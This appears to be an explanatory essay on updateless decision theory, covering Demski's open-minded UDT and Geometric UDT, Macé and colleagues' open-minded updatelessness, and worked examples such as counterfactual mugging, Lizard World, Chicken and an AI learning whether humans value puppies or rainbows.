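The worse an agent's early beliefs are, the more it can gain by replacing its prior. But it is hard to say when a prior is wrong. A coin that lands tails doesn't show that one half was the wrong probability for heads, and an agent that chose a new prior after every surprise would just be updating. Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent should still be able to change its prior, and he uses two examples to show what goes wrong if it can't.

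### The weekly demand

Omega plays counterfactual mugging, the coin lands tails, and the agent hands over $100. Omega then comes back every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

UDT pays every time because its prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so the hundredth payment is as good a deal ex ante as the first. Demski assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the agent and that later weeks count for less, which keeps the total finite. If each week counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, paying forever is worth $4,950/0.01 = $495,000 ex ante, and never paying is worth $0.

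Demski suspects that many people who would gladly pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth. For anyone who wouldn't, he suggests replacing the coin with a binary digit of pi. One commenter still saw no difference between this game and a single mugging with a recurring payment. Another would pay if the game used a coin, but never if it used a digit of pi. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition. Repetition does seem to add little, since the agent learns nothing about the coin after the first visit.

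### Lizard World

In Demski's second example, the agent's prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and give a large reward to any agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do, leaving aside the reward. The agent turns out to be on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100.

Suppose the reward is worth R dollars and Lizard World has prior probability p. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) ex ante, and refusing is worth R × p. If p is 0.5, the agent refuses whenever R is above $4,950. If p is one in a million, it refuses whenever R is above about $4.95 billion. So a very unlikely world can determine what the agent does on Earth if the reward in that world is large enough. The arithmetic is the same as for No-mega, who rewards those who would refuse Omega. But this agent can see that it is on Earth,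 and this doesn't change its choice because UDT never lowers p. The lizards care only about what the policy prescribes, so the problem is fair in the sense that the tiling theorems require.

People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging usually assume that its prior matches the description of the game. Demski finds it more realistic to imagine an agent that has been around for a while and has good evidence that it is facing Omega. To conclude that this agent pays, we also have to assume that nothing else in its prior outweighs Omega's offer. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn about many kinds of world, and a broad prior is likely to include some possibilities that do outweigh the offer.

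One commenter objected that updateful agents have the same problem. An agent might think that a god who never intervenes will probably reward it after death for not eating apples, and so go hungry even when apples are available. Demski agreed but thought that updateful agents have better remedies. Evidence can make the god less likely, a preference for simple hypotheses can give the god a low probability from the start, and the agent's designers can correct its estimates of how good its options are. Evidence and correction don't reduce the prior weight that UDT gives to the lizards, and Demski doubts that a preference for simplicity would reliably rule them out.

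Another commenter pointed out that for every world that rewards a policy, there might be one that punishes it, so the effects could cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem by claiming that UDT would probably fail to learn at all. He still claimed that strange possibilities would often influence it more than what it knew about its own branch. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but the size of the remaining effect depends on the prior, and nobody has calculated it for a realistic prior.

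### Two conditions on learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the probabilities it would have if it conditioned on everything it had observed by time n.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and eventually exceeds any given number.

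No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT in the weekly demand. P₀ gives heads a probability of one half, so an agent that maximises by P₀ pays. P₁ already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, so an agent that maximises by P₁ refuses. Learning-UDT requires the agent to make both choices from some week onwards. The condition therefore restricts the prior as well as the agent, since it requires a prior under which old cross-branch effects eventually stop mattering.

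An agent can satisfy Eventual Learning here, but it will stop paying at some point. Suppose it always acts on what it had observed 100 weeks earlier. It pays for the first 100 weeks and then refuses. With the same discounting as before, this policy is worth about $314,000 before the toss, which is $181,000 less than paying forever. The agent would then pay up to that difference to be rewritten as one that never stops, so Eventual Learning is not reflectively stable in this game.

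In return, Lizard World stops influencing the agent once 100 weeks have passed since it saw that it was on Earth. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because it updates on each toss only long after it has answered. At any one time, the agent is partly updateless, but its partition becomes finer as it gets older.

Eventual Learning doesn't specify how fast an agent should learn. If f(t) = t, the agent uses each observation immediately and is fully updateful. Demski wants slower learning, so that the agent can find out that it is in a mugging and still pay. He uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, although people who say UDT solves a decision problem implicitly assume the agent has learned which problem it faces. He doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality.

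### Whether the prior deserves trust

Demski then imagines a defender of UDT replying that UDT departs from what is best in its own branch only when it has a good reason, and that Demski wants UDT to ignore such reasons. Demski sees two ways to make UDT learn. We could change the decision theory so that it eventually ignores old cross-branch effects, or we could keep the theory and choose a prior that limits them.

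The defender rejects both. Ignoring old effects amounts to updating, so an agent that does it has an incentive to rewrite itself. An agent whose prior limits the effects is deluding itself unless they really are limited, and nothing seems to stop Omega from calling every week.

Demski grants that the weekly demand and Lizard World are possible. He first replies that UDT agents might also have an incentive to rewrite themselves, since nobody had proved otherwise and an agent with a broad prior might change itself out of ignorance. The theorem that he and his colleagues sketched the following year weakens this reply for ideal agents, because it covers UDT 1.1 with any prior. His main reply, which doesn't depend on tiling, concerns whether an agent should trust its prior. He accepts that an agent that does can do no better than to be updateless, but he doesn't think it has to trust its prior.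 When we set up a decision problem, we stipulate that the prior describes the situation well. In real life, an agent's prior might give it a reason to act that isn't a good one.

The defender answers that an agent has no choice but to trust its prior, which is its own best description of the world. If it uses its own probabilities to compare sets of beliefs by the decisions they would lead to, its own beliefs come out on top. Demski objects that this holds only for beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers without knowing what they are. Her trust takes the form

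P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y,

which means that if she found out that Bob gave X probability y, she would do the same. She can trust her own later beliefs in the same way.

The defender points out that Bob's probabilities are then just another observation for Alice. With UDT, she can already choose a policy that responds to them, so she doesn't need to change her prior. Demski replies that Alice would have to consider everything Bob might believe, which she may not be able to do if his mind is as large as hers. But he worries that this reply makes changing one's prior sound like a shortcut for agents with too little computing power, while UDT remains the ideal.

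### An AI that has to learn our prior

To avoid that impression, Demski supposes that we know exactly what humans value, can build a working UDT agent, and only have to give it a prior. The defender suggests using our own, but we don't know exactly what it is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to P₁ and P₂ (here two rival priors, not stages in one agent's learning), and the AI will be able to work out which is ours. If P₁ is ours, an AI that gave equal weight to both might do something we would consider a catastrophe. Even the defender agrees that we would want the AI to update on which prior is ours.

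One commenter didn't see why this required updating, since UDT can already follow the policy "find out which prior is ours, then act on it", just as it could study the ten doors before opening one.

Demski replied that this works only if what happens under one hypothesis doesn't depend on what the agent does under the other. For example, suppose P₁ gives no probability to Lizard World and P₂ gives it one half. An AI that thinks each prior is equally likely to be ours gives it one quarter. The lizards will pay $20,000, but only to an AI that would refuse Omega whichever prior turned out to be ours. Refusing is worth 0.25 × $20,000 = $5,000, and paying is worth 0.75 × $4,950, or about $3,713. So the AI refuses Omega even after it has established that P₁ is ours. If it updated on that fact, it would pay, as we would want it to.

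The trade argument still applies to this AI. Before it knows which prior is ours, it would want to bind itself to refuse, because its mixed prior favours refusing. But we have no reason to share that preference, since we would reject the mixed prior if we knew our own. This is a good argument for designing an AI to update on our prior. Demski goes on to apply it to an agent choosing a prior for itself. He thinks we are also still working out which prior to endorse, so we should be updateful about it too. It is less clear that the argument works here, because nobody else's prior can settle what counts as the right answer for us.

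We can't use accuracy to choose the prior either. The most accurate prior about Omega's coin would have given tails a probability of 1, and an agent with that prior would never pay. Demski therefore thinks we need some other standard for priors. He suggests calling a coin fair if we can naturally see its toss as part of a long sequence with about half heads and no pattern we could exploit. But this doesn't settle the case of the weekly demand, because the coin is as fair as any other if we count tosses but has come up tails a hundred times out of a hundred if we count weeks.

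A critic argued that updating on which beliefs we endorse is no safer than any other updating, because our beliefs are part of the world and another agent could reward or punish us for revising them. Demski was content to assume that nobody does this, as long as the resulting theory still behaved reasonably if somebody did.

### Possibilities the agent never conceived

A prior can also be poor because it leaves out a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish being unsure whether something is true from never having thought of it, as when a board game player doesn't know a certain rule exists. They call it awareness growth when an agent first thinks of such a possibility.

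Conditioning can't handle this. If an agent has thought only of X and Y and is certain that one of them is true, no amount of conditioning will give any probability to a third possibility, Z. The agent needs a new prior that includes Z. Macé and colleagues describe two kinds of updateless agent:

- A closed-minded agent ignores what it has become aware of and sticks to its plan.
- An open-minded agent works out what its prior should have been at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. Of the policies that fit what it has already done, it follows the one that this prior ranks highest.

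The term comes from open-minded Bayesianism, which *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) describes as an inductive logic that can take in statistical hypotheses proposed during learning. An open-minded updateless agent also adds hypotheses, but it doesn't condition on its observations before choosing a policy. Its position resembles Meacham's, except that the initial probabilities change whenever the agent thinks of something new.

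Closed-mindedness is dynamically consistent, but Macé and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable if the prior leaves out something important. It can also leave the agent without a plan. If the agent discovers a rule of the board game that forbids its planned move, its old policy may not include an alternative.

### Chicken with a crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor dares or swerves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. If the predictor swerves, her best reply is to dare, for a payoff of 0. If the predictor dares, she gets −1 for swerving and −10 for daring, since they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and makes its own best reply. It swerves if she would dare whatever it did, and it dares if she would swerve in response.

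Alice also has to consider a "crazy" predictor that always dares. Let p be its prior probability. Her two main policies have these ex ante values:

always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

swerve if the predictor dares: (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1

Always daring is therefore better if p is below 1/10, and swerving is better if p is above it.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects a policy of always daring to be worth 0, so she plans to follow it. The predictor then dares, and Alice realizes that it may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway, but if she is open-minded, she asks what p should have been. If she thinks she should have given equal probability to both types, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

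Alice has not simply learned from what she saw. If her policy is to dare, a normal predictor would have swerved, so this one's daring proves that it is crazy. An updateful Alice would therefore swerve, whatever p was. An open-minded Alice who decides that p should have been 0.05 dares and crashes. She accepts a loss of 10 in this branch to avoid losing 1 in the much likelier branch where the predictor is normal.

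| How Alice decides after the predictor dares | Rebuilt p = 0.05 | Rebuilt p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded | Dares | Swerves |
| Updateful | Swerves | Swerves |

Open-mindedness is therefore a smaller departure from UDT than Eventual Learning is. In the weekly demand, the agent had always considered tails a possibility, so an open-minded agent keeps paying. It also keeps giving the lizards the same weight unless it finds a better way to set priors. Macé and colleagues would like agents to be able to revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them, but leave this to later work.

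### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor can take advantage of Alice if she would set p above 1/10. It foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. Alice gets −1. A closed-minded Alice would have got 0, because the predictor would have swerved. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary can gain by making it aware of something, and the agent does worse against that adversary as a result.

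Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that is open-minded except where this would make it exploitable. In this game, it always dares. The normal predictor can't exploit it, but when p is 0.5, its policy is worth −5 by the prior it now thinks it should have had. So an agent can't always follow the best policy by its rebuilt prior and also avoid exploitation. They prefer the best policy. On their view, if Alice endorses her new prior and won't accept a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that some predictors will exploit her.

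They don't prove that an open-minded agent will want to stay open-minded. They think it would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness took more computation, if it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse, or if others responded differently to an agent with a fixed policy. The last seems likely in Chicken, where a policy that is easier to predict can also be a more effective threat.

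### Becoming aware and learning

Macé and colleagues' proposal depends on separating what an agent has become aware of from what it has learned. To rebuild a prior, an agent has to remove its empirical evidence while keeping everything it has understood by thinking, and one commenter doubted that the two are so distinct. Even if they are, other agents can influence what the agent becomes aware of. They can commit to outlandish strategies so that the agent includes those strategies in its prior and gives in to them, which restarts the commitment race.

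Macé and colleagues replied that this is the exploitation they had already accepted. If Alice had known from the start that crazy predictors were possible, she would have wanted to swerve, so she is no worse off than a fully aware agent. Others can gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know about anyway. The commenter answered that people who give in to threats could say something similar, but granted that a rebuilt prior may be harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, because it wouldn't change in response to an act the agent had already thought possible.

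The reply works if Alice has a good way of deciding what p should have been. Macé and colleagues treat this as an input to their theory, but it can change her decision. For example, she could give equal weight to every type of predictor she thinks of, though they describe this as unrealistic. With two types, p is 1/2 and she swerves. If she thinks of nine more that all behave like the normal one, p falls to 1/11 and she dares. An adversary could then change her decision just by choosing which possibilities to bring to her attention.

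Under another rule, reverse Bayesianism, an agent that thinks of a new hypothesis keeps the ratios between the probabilities of its old ones. If it thought X three times as likely as Y and now gives a new hypothesis Z a probability of 0.2, X gets 0.6 and Y gets 0.2. Macé and colleagues note that philosophers have objected to this as a general rule, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. A detective who thinks the butler is more likely than the gardener to be the thief may change her mind when it occurs to her that a tunnel could lead from the garden to the safe, even though she has seen nothing new.

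The line is hardest to draw for logical facts. An agent might first think of a mathematical statement when it sees a proof of it. To act open-mindedly, it would have to work out what probability it should have given the statement without the proof. Macé and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to do this, but say that every theory relying on a prior over logical facts has the same problem. *Open problem* asks for a prior of this kind that an agent can compute and that leads to reasonable decisions.

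### Commitments an agent can revoke

Another commenter thought any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in Chicken, where a player wins by being unable to back down. If crazy predictors are possible, Alice should include them in her probabilities from the start. She can't justify a different policy by saying she is about to learn better, because a rational agent can't expect new evidence to shift its probabilities in a particular direction.

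Macé and colleagues replied that Alice doesn't expect to find crazy predictors more likely later, because at first she hasn't thought of them at all. She could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which might make her more cautious about committing, but she would still have to decide what to do once she thought of something specific. They also said that a "crazy" predictor could be rational but have unusual preferences. In a more realistic negotiation, the other side might have committed to a principle of fairness that Alice had never considered.

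They said that Alice gives up no expected value, judged by the prior she now thinks she should have had. The commenter was more interested in how common crazy predictors really are. Suppose Alice would set p at 0.5, but only 1 per cent of predictors are crazy. She averages −1 by swerving, while a closed-minded Alice averages −0.1. If half of predictors are crazy, the closed-minded Alice averages −5. Being open-minded does better in this game only if more than a tenth of predictors are crazy. Alice also has to judge whether that is true when she rebuilds her prior.

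## Bargaining between hypotheses as a middle course

An agent that doesn't know which values or which prior is right could let the possibilities bargain with each other. Garrabrant and Diffractor, the pseudonymous writer of *UDT1.01*, both suggested this to Demski, who left it as an open problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He made a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025), partly to give an explicit model of some ideas from Macé and colleagues. His agent chooses a complete policy in advance, as UDT 1.1 does, but it rejects any policy that would do worse than updating under even one of its hypotheses.

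### Puppies and rainbows

Demski imagines an AI whose makers have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows, at even odds. In the rainbow world, where humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth 0. In the puppy world, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and rainbows are worth 0. The AI will work out which world it is in within three seconds of starting up. It has four policies, with these ex ante values:

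| Policy | If humans care only about their own world | If humans care equally about both worlds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

When humans care only about their own world, following the evidence is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, so UDT follows it. This is the separable case again, and an updateful AI would do the same.

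When humans care equally about both worlds, they have nosy values. Those who value rainbows want them just as much in the puppy world, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, which is more than 95. So a UDT agent will make rainbows even after it becomes certain that humans value puppies.

With these numbers, always making rainbows beats following the evidence only if the values are very nosy. If humans care n times as much about the other world as about their own, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50n, which exceeds 95 only if n is above 0.9. Uneven odds lower the threshold. If the AI starts out 90 per cent confident that humans value rainbows, following the evidence is worth 99 and always making rainbows is worth 90 + 90n, so n only has to be above 0.1.

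### Caring about a world that isn't actual

A utility function scores each world by what is true in it. Demski argues that people in the puppy world can still care about the rainbow world, because one world can contain facts about another. In the puppy world, there may be a fact about what the AI would have done if humans had valued rainbows. Someone there might also run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and people with nosy values could care about the puppies in it. Even mathematics may contain good enough descriptions of both worlds, if mathematical statements are true or false. Demski gives the example of someone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life (a simple mathematical system that evolves by fixed rules) whether or not anyone ever runs them on a computer.

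The same problem can arise even when nobody cares about other worlds for their own sake. Suppose that in the puppy world, Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the AI does there. Ordinary puppy lovers then have a stake in what the AI would do in the rainbow world.

The AI's makers could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy. One commenter suggested a simpler fix, in which the AI makes its own actions fit the values it finds around it, instead of trying to make everything everywhere fit them. The AI would then follow the evidence. But if humans do care about other worlds, this fix leaves out part of what they care about.

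### The bargaining rule

Demski instead treats the choice of policy as a bargain. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, …, Hₙ, here one for each thing humans might value. A policy's payoff under Hᵢ is its expected utility if Hᵢ is true. Let b be the policy an updateful agent would follow, whose payoffs are the disagreement point. The agent chooses

the f that maximises the product, over all i, of (E[u | Hᵢ, π = f] − E[u | Hᵢ, π = b]),

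with no factor negative. Each factor is the gain over updating under one hypothesis.

This is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Demski says he chose it mostly out of habit and that other solutions might work too. One advantage is that it needs no exchange rate between puppies and rainbows. If we multiply every utility under one hypothesis by 10, every policy's product also rises tenfold, and the agent's choice stays the same.

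Demski's formula doesn't include the condition that no factor is negative, but a commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the nosy case, an AI that made nothing would have "gains" of −100 and −90, whose product is 9,000. Without the condition, the AI would therefore prefer making nothing to following the evidence.

The choice of b is also open. One option is the policy of an updateful evidential agent. Another is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Either way, a hypothesis has more influence on b as evidence for it builds up. If the evidence settles the matter, humans who value puppies will do at least as well as they would have with an updateful AI.

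In the nosy case, an updateful AI makes whatever humans turn out to value, so the disagreement payoffs are 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The four policies compare with this as follows:

| Policy | Payoff if humans value rainbows | Payoff if humans value puppies | Gains over updating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | +100 and −90 |
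| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | −100 and +90 |
| Make what they don't value | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |

Dividing the resources doesn't create any trade. If the AI moves a tenth of either world's resources from puppies to rainbows, the rainbow payoff rises by 10 and the puppy payoff falls by 9. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so the rule can only return the disagreement payoffs. The rule protects humans who value puppies from an all-rainbow universe, but it doesn't require the AI to follow the evidence, because making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world gives the same payoffs.

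### A variant with gains from trade

Suppose each world is better at making what humans in the other world value, so the two sides can trade. Humans still care equally about both worlds. (The numbers in this illustration are not Demski's.)

| Where the AI is | Value of the rainbows it can make | Value of the puppies it can make |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rainbow world | 100 | 180 |
| Puppy world | 200 | 90 |

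An updateful AI makes rainbows in the rainbow world and puppies in the puppy world, which again gives payoffs of 100 and 90. If it swaps, it makes rainbows in the puppy world for a payoff of 200 and puppies in the rainbow world for a payoff of 180. The gains are 100 and 90, and their product is 9,000.

No division of resources does better. If the AI moves a small share ε of the rainbow world's resources back to rainbows, the gains become 100 + 100ε and 90 − 180ε, and the product falls. Moving a share of the puppy world's resources back to puppies also lowers the product. Always making rainbows isn't allowed, because it leaves the puppy payoff at 0.

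At even odds, UDT swaps too, since swapping is worth 190 ex ante and always making rainbows is worth 150. But if the AI starts out 90 per cent confident that humans value rainbows, swapping is worth 198 and always making rainbows is worth 270, so UDT always makes rainbows. The bargaining rule still swaps, because it doesn't use the probabilities of the two hypotheses and the AI will learn which one is true in any case.

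Humans in the puppy world might find this arrangement hard to accept. They want puppies but get a universe full of rainbows, and the puppies they receive in return are in a world that isn't actual. If they care less than half as much about that world as about their own, the 180 there is worth less to them than the 90 they gave up. An AI that overestimated how nosy human values are could therefore do a lot of harm by trading on humans' behalf.

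### Which bargains the rule accepts

We can apply the same rule to the earlier cases by treating each branch as a hypothesis. The AI keeps Earth, because handing it over would leave Earth worse off than updating does. If the two planets can exchange gifts that leave both better off, the AI sends its gift. The agent also pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, because both selves gain.

It therefore accepts bargains in which every branch gains and refuses those in which one branch loses so that another can gain. In Demski's older terms, it is updateless in all-upside cases but not in mixed-upside ones such as counterfactual mugging. He had seen this difficulty in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* but could only vaguely imagine that an agent might accept some muggings as part of a larger deal.

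He did try a small calculation, in which the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times about the same coin. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. If it never pays, the product is 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying twice leaves it with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times leaves it with $30,500 on heads and $200 on tails, for a product of 6,100,000. So it pays twice and then stops, which may be close to what people who tire of the weekly demand have in mind.

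But this calculation sets the disagreement point at $0, even though an agent that never pays has $500 in both branches. If the disagreement point is $500, as in Geometric UDT, even one payment leaves the tails branch below it, so the agent never pays.

Demski thinks the rule also works for an agent that is unsure which prior is right, since we can treat "humans value puppies" as one more fact about the world for a prior to cover. For example, if our prior gave Lizard World no probability, an AI unsure of our prior couldn't refuse Omega for the lizards' sake, because refusing would be a loss according to our prior.

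### Expected utility under another prior

The rule multiplies gains instead of adding up expected utilities, but Demski argues that the agent is still coherent because the policy the rule picks is Pareto-optimal. This means that no other policy has a higher payoff under one hypothesis without a lower payoff under another. Complete class theorems then imply that the policy maximises expected utility under some prior.

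With two hypotheses, we can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its payoff under each hypothesis on a separate axis. Since the agent can choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. At any Pareto-optimal point, we can draw a straight line that touches the edge of the shape without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the weight of each hypothesis in the new prior, and no policy has a higher weighted total payoff than the one at that point.

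In the original nosy case, moving resources to rainbows gains 100 for every 90 it loses. Weights of 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies balance this. All four policies are then worth about 94.7, so an agent with this prior is indifferent between always making rainbows and following the evidence, and the bargaining rule has to break the tie. In the variant with trade, swapping is best for any weight on rainbows between about 0.31 and 0.64, including the original one half.

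Demski calls the agent's original prior "honest" and the new one "fair". An agent using the honest prior may ignore the correct hypothesis about human values even when the evidence for it is overwhelming. The fair prior rules this out. He named the theory after Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality*, though he considers the connection weak because his agent satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory and Garrabrant's doesn't.

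The fair prior depends on what each hypothesis stands to gain or lose, and therefore on the whole set of available policies, so it isn't a set of beliefs in the usual sense. If puppies were worth only 45, the prior would give rainbows a weight of about 0.31, even though the agent would have no new evidence about what humans value.

The agent's policy is coherent whichever prior it uses to judge rewrites of itself, but the agent is reflectively stable only if it doesn't use the honest prior for this. If it uses the fair prior here too, it is UDT 1.1 with an unusual prior, and the theorem of Demski and his colleagues covers it as long as Policy Fairness holds. If it uses the honest prior, it would sacrifice up to 5 units of utility to become an agent that always makes rainbows.

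### How to divide the prior

The agent also has to decide what counts as a separate hypothesis. In counterfactual mugging, if "the coin is fair and Omega is honest" is a single hypothesis, paying is better than refusing under it, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying is a loss under one of them, so the agent refuses. So the choice of hypotheses determines whether the agent pays, much as the choice of partition did for an agent that simply updates.

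Splitting a hypothesis can change the outcome of the bargain even when the split seems irrelevant. Suppose that, in the variant with trade, we split the rainbow hypothesis into three that differ only about the weather on a distant planet. The rainbow gain now enters the product three times. The AI therefore moves an eighth of the rainbow world's resources back to rainbows, which raises the rainbow payoff from 200 to 212.5 and lowers the puppy payoff from 180 to 157.5.

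To reduce this effect, Demski suggests raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability before multiplying. Three copies of a hypothesis, each with a third of its probability, then count exactly as much as the original. When the AI is 90 per cent confident in rainbows, this version gives payoffs of 235 and 117, so it favours the more likely hypothesis but still gives weight to the other. It doesn't help with the mugging, because paying still produces a loss on tails.

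One commenter worried that the powers would favour unlikely hypotheses when the gains are less than 1, because a small power brings a small number closer to 1. This seems mistaken, because measuring the gains in smaller units makes them as large as we like and multiplies every policy's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A subtler problem is that trading probability against utility changes the powers, so this version can choose differently under two descriptions of the same ex ante preferences.

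### Opposed hypotheses

The product also fails when two hypotheses are directly opposed. Suppose we add two hypotheses to the variant with trade, one that humans want as many paperclips as possible and one that they want as few as possible. Anything that raises one payoff lowers the other, so neither can gain under a policy the rule allows. Swapping now scores 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as updating, even though swapping is better under two hypotheses and worse under none.

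A commenter asked whether a single pair like this spoils the whole bargain, and Demski confirmed that it does. The puppy and rainbow hypotheses in his nosy case are such a pair, so adding them to a larger bargain would block all the other hypotheses' gains.

An agent could handle an isolated pair of opposed hypotheses by multiplying only the gains of hypotheses that can gain something. This wouldn't help if the agent considered such a broad range of utility functions that each had an exact opposite. Any policy that was better than updating under one hypothesis would then be worse under another, and Demski expects this to be common with machine learning methods. He suggests that the policy might only have to be Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen to almost certainly include human values. He doesn't say how to choose the coalition, and the designers would already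 need to know quite a lot about human values to do so.

### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

One commenter raised the most basic objection, which is that the AI should always make rainbows. If humans don't care which world their puppies or rainbows are in, there is no point in finding out which world it is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter thought this seemed wrong only because real humans want their values to come out of a good process of reflection, and that a properly built AI would follow that process instead of averaging over its possible results.

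Demski's reply depends on what the even odds mean. If they mean that we value puppies and rainbows equally, he agrees that the AI should make rainbows. But if they describe our uncertainty about values we already have and can't fully articulate, he thinks the AI should serve those values, whichever they are. The commenter answered that nosiness removes this difference, because either set of values would apply equally in both worlds.

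Demski then compared his approach to that of a statistician who assumes that a quantity has some true value and looks for a method that works whatever that value is. Always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if humans valued puppies. He claimed that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they turn out to be.

This claim seems too strong. If humans have nosy values and love rainbows, always making rainbows gives a payoff of 200, but Geometric UDT gives only 100. The rule guarantees that we do at least as well as with an updateful AI, not that we do as well as with UDT. Demski came close to conceding this in an earlier draft attached to his reply, which says that the expected benefit of having an AI learn our values depends on those values not being nosy.

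He also mentioned another possible justification: treating our uncertainty about values as Knightian, meaning that we don't assign probabilities to the hypotheses. If we then judged each policy by its worst case, following the evidence would score 90 and always making rainbows would score 0. Demski hadn't been relying on this argument, but he may need something like it, because the commenter's arithmetic is right if we accept the even odds and the nosy values.

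### Updating on what one might care about

In February 2026, Demski sketched a more general account of what an agent should update on. It starts with a partition of the possible worlds that represents the agent's moral uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about what to care about. The agent's policy must be Pareto-optimal across the cells. With only one cell, the agent is certain what it cares about, and the requirement reduces to ordinary UDT. If the agent treats every fact as a moral fact, Demski thinks it can be fully updateful.

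Between these extremes, the agent updates on facts relevant to what it might care about and stays updateless about the rest, much as the respondent proposed for chantiel's AI. Its selves can want different things because they have learned different moral facts, but they still share the purpose that, for Demski, makes them one agent. This also lets him accept an agent's refusal to pay Omega, since an agent that cares only about the real world may count how the coin landed as part of its moral uncertainty.

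Demski says he hasn't worked out the details, and Pareto-optimality alone doesn't seem to give the results he wants. Always making rainbows is Pareto-optimal in the nosy case, so Pareto-optimality doesn't protect humans who value puppies. The agent would need a disagreement point or some other standard of fairness to rule that policy out.

Pareto-optimality also doesn't allow full updating, even with the finest partition. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an updateful agent that takes its other self's choice as given does worse than one that always pays, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Its policy therefore isn't Pareto-optimal, even if it counts the coin as a moral fact. A Pareto-optimal agent would have to pay here, though it could still refuse in the original mugging.

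The proposal also needs a way to tell which facts are moral. As with value-relevant facts, the agent's ex ante choices can't settle this. If the agent may decide for itself, it can avoid any one-sided bargain by declaring that the fact in question bears on what it cares about.
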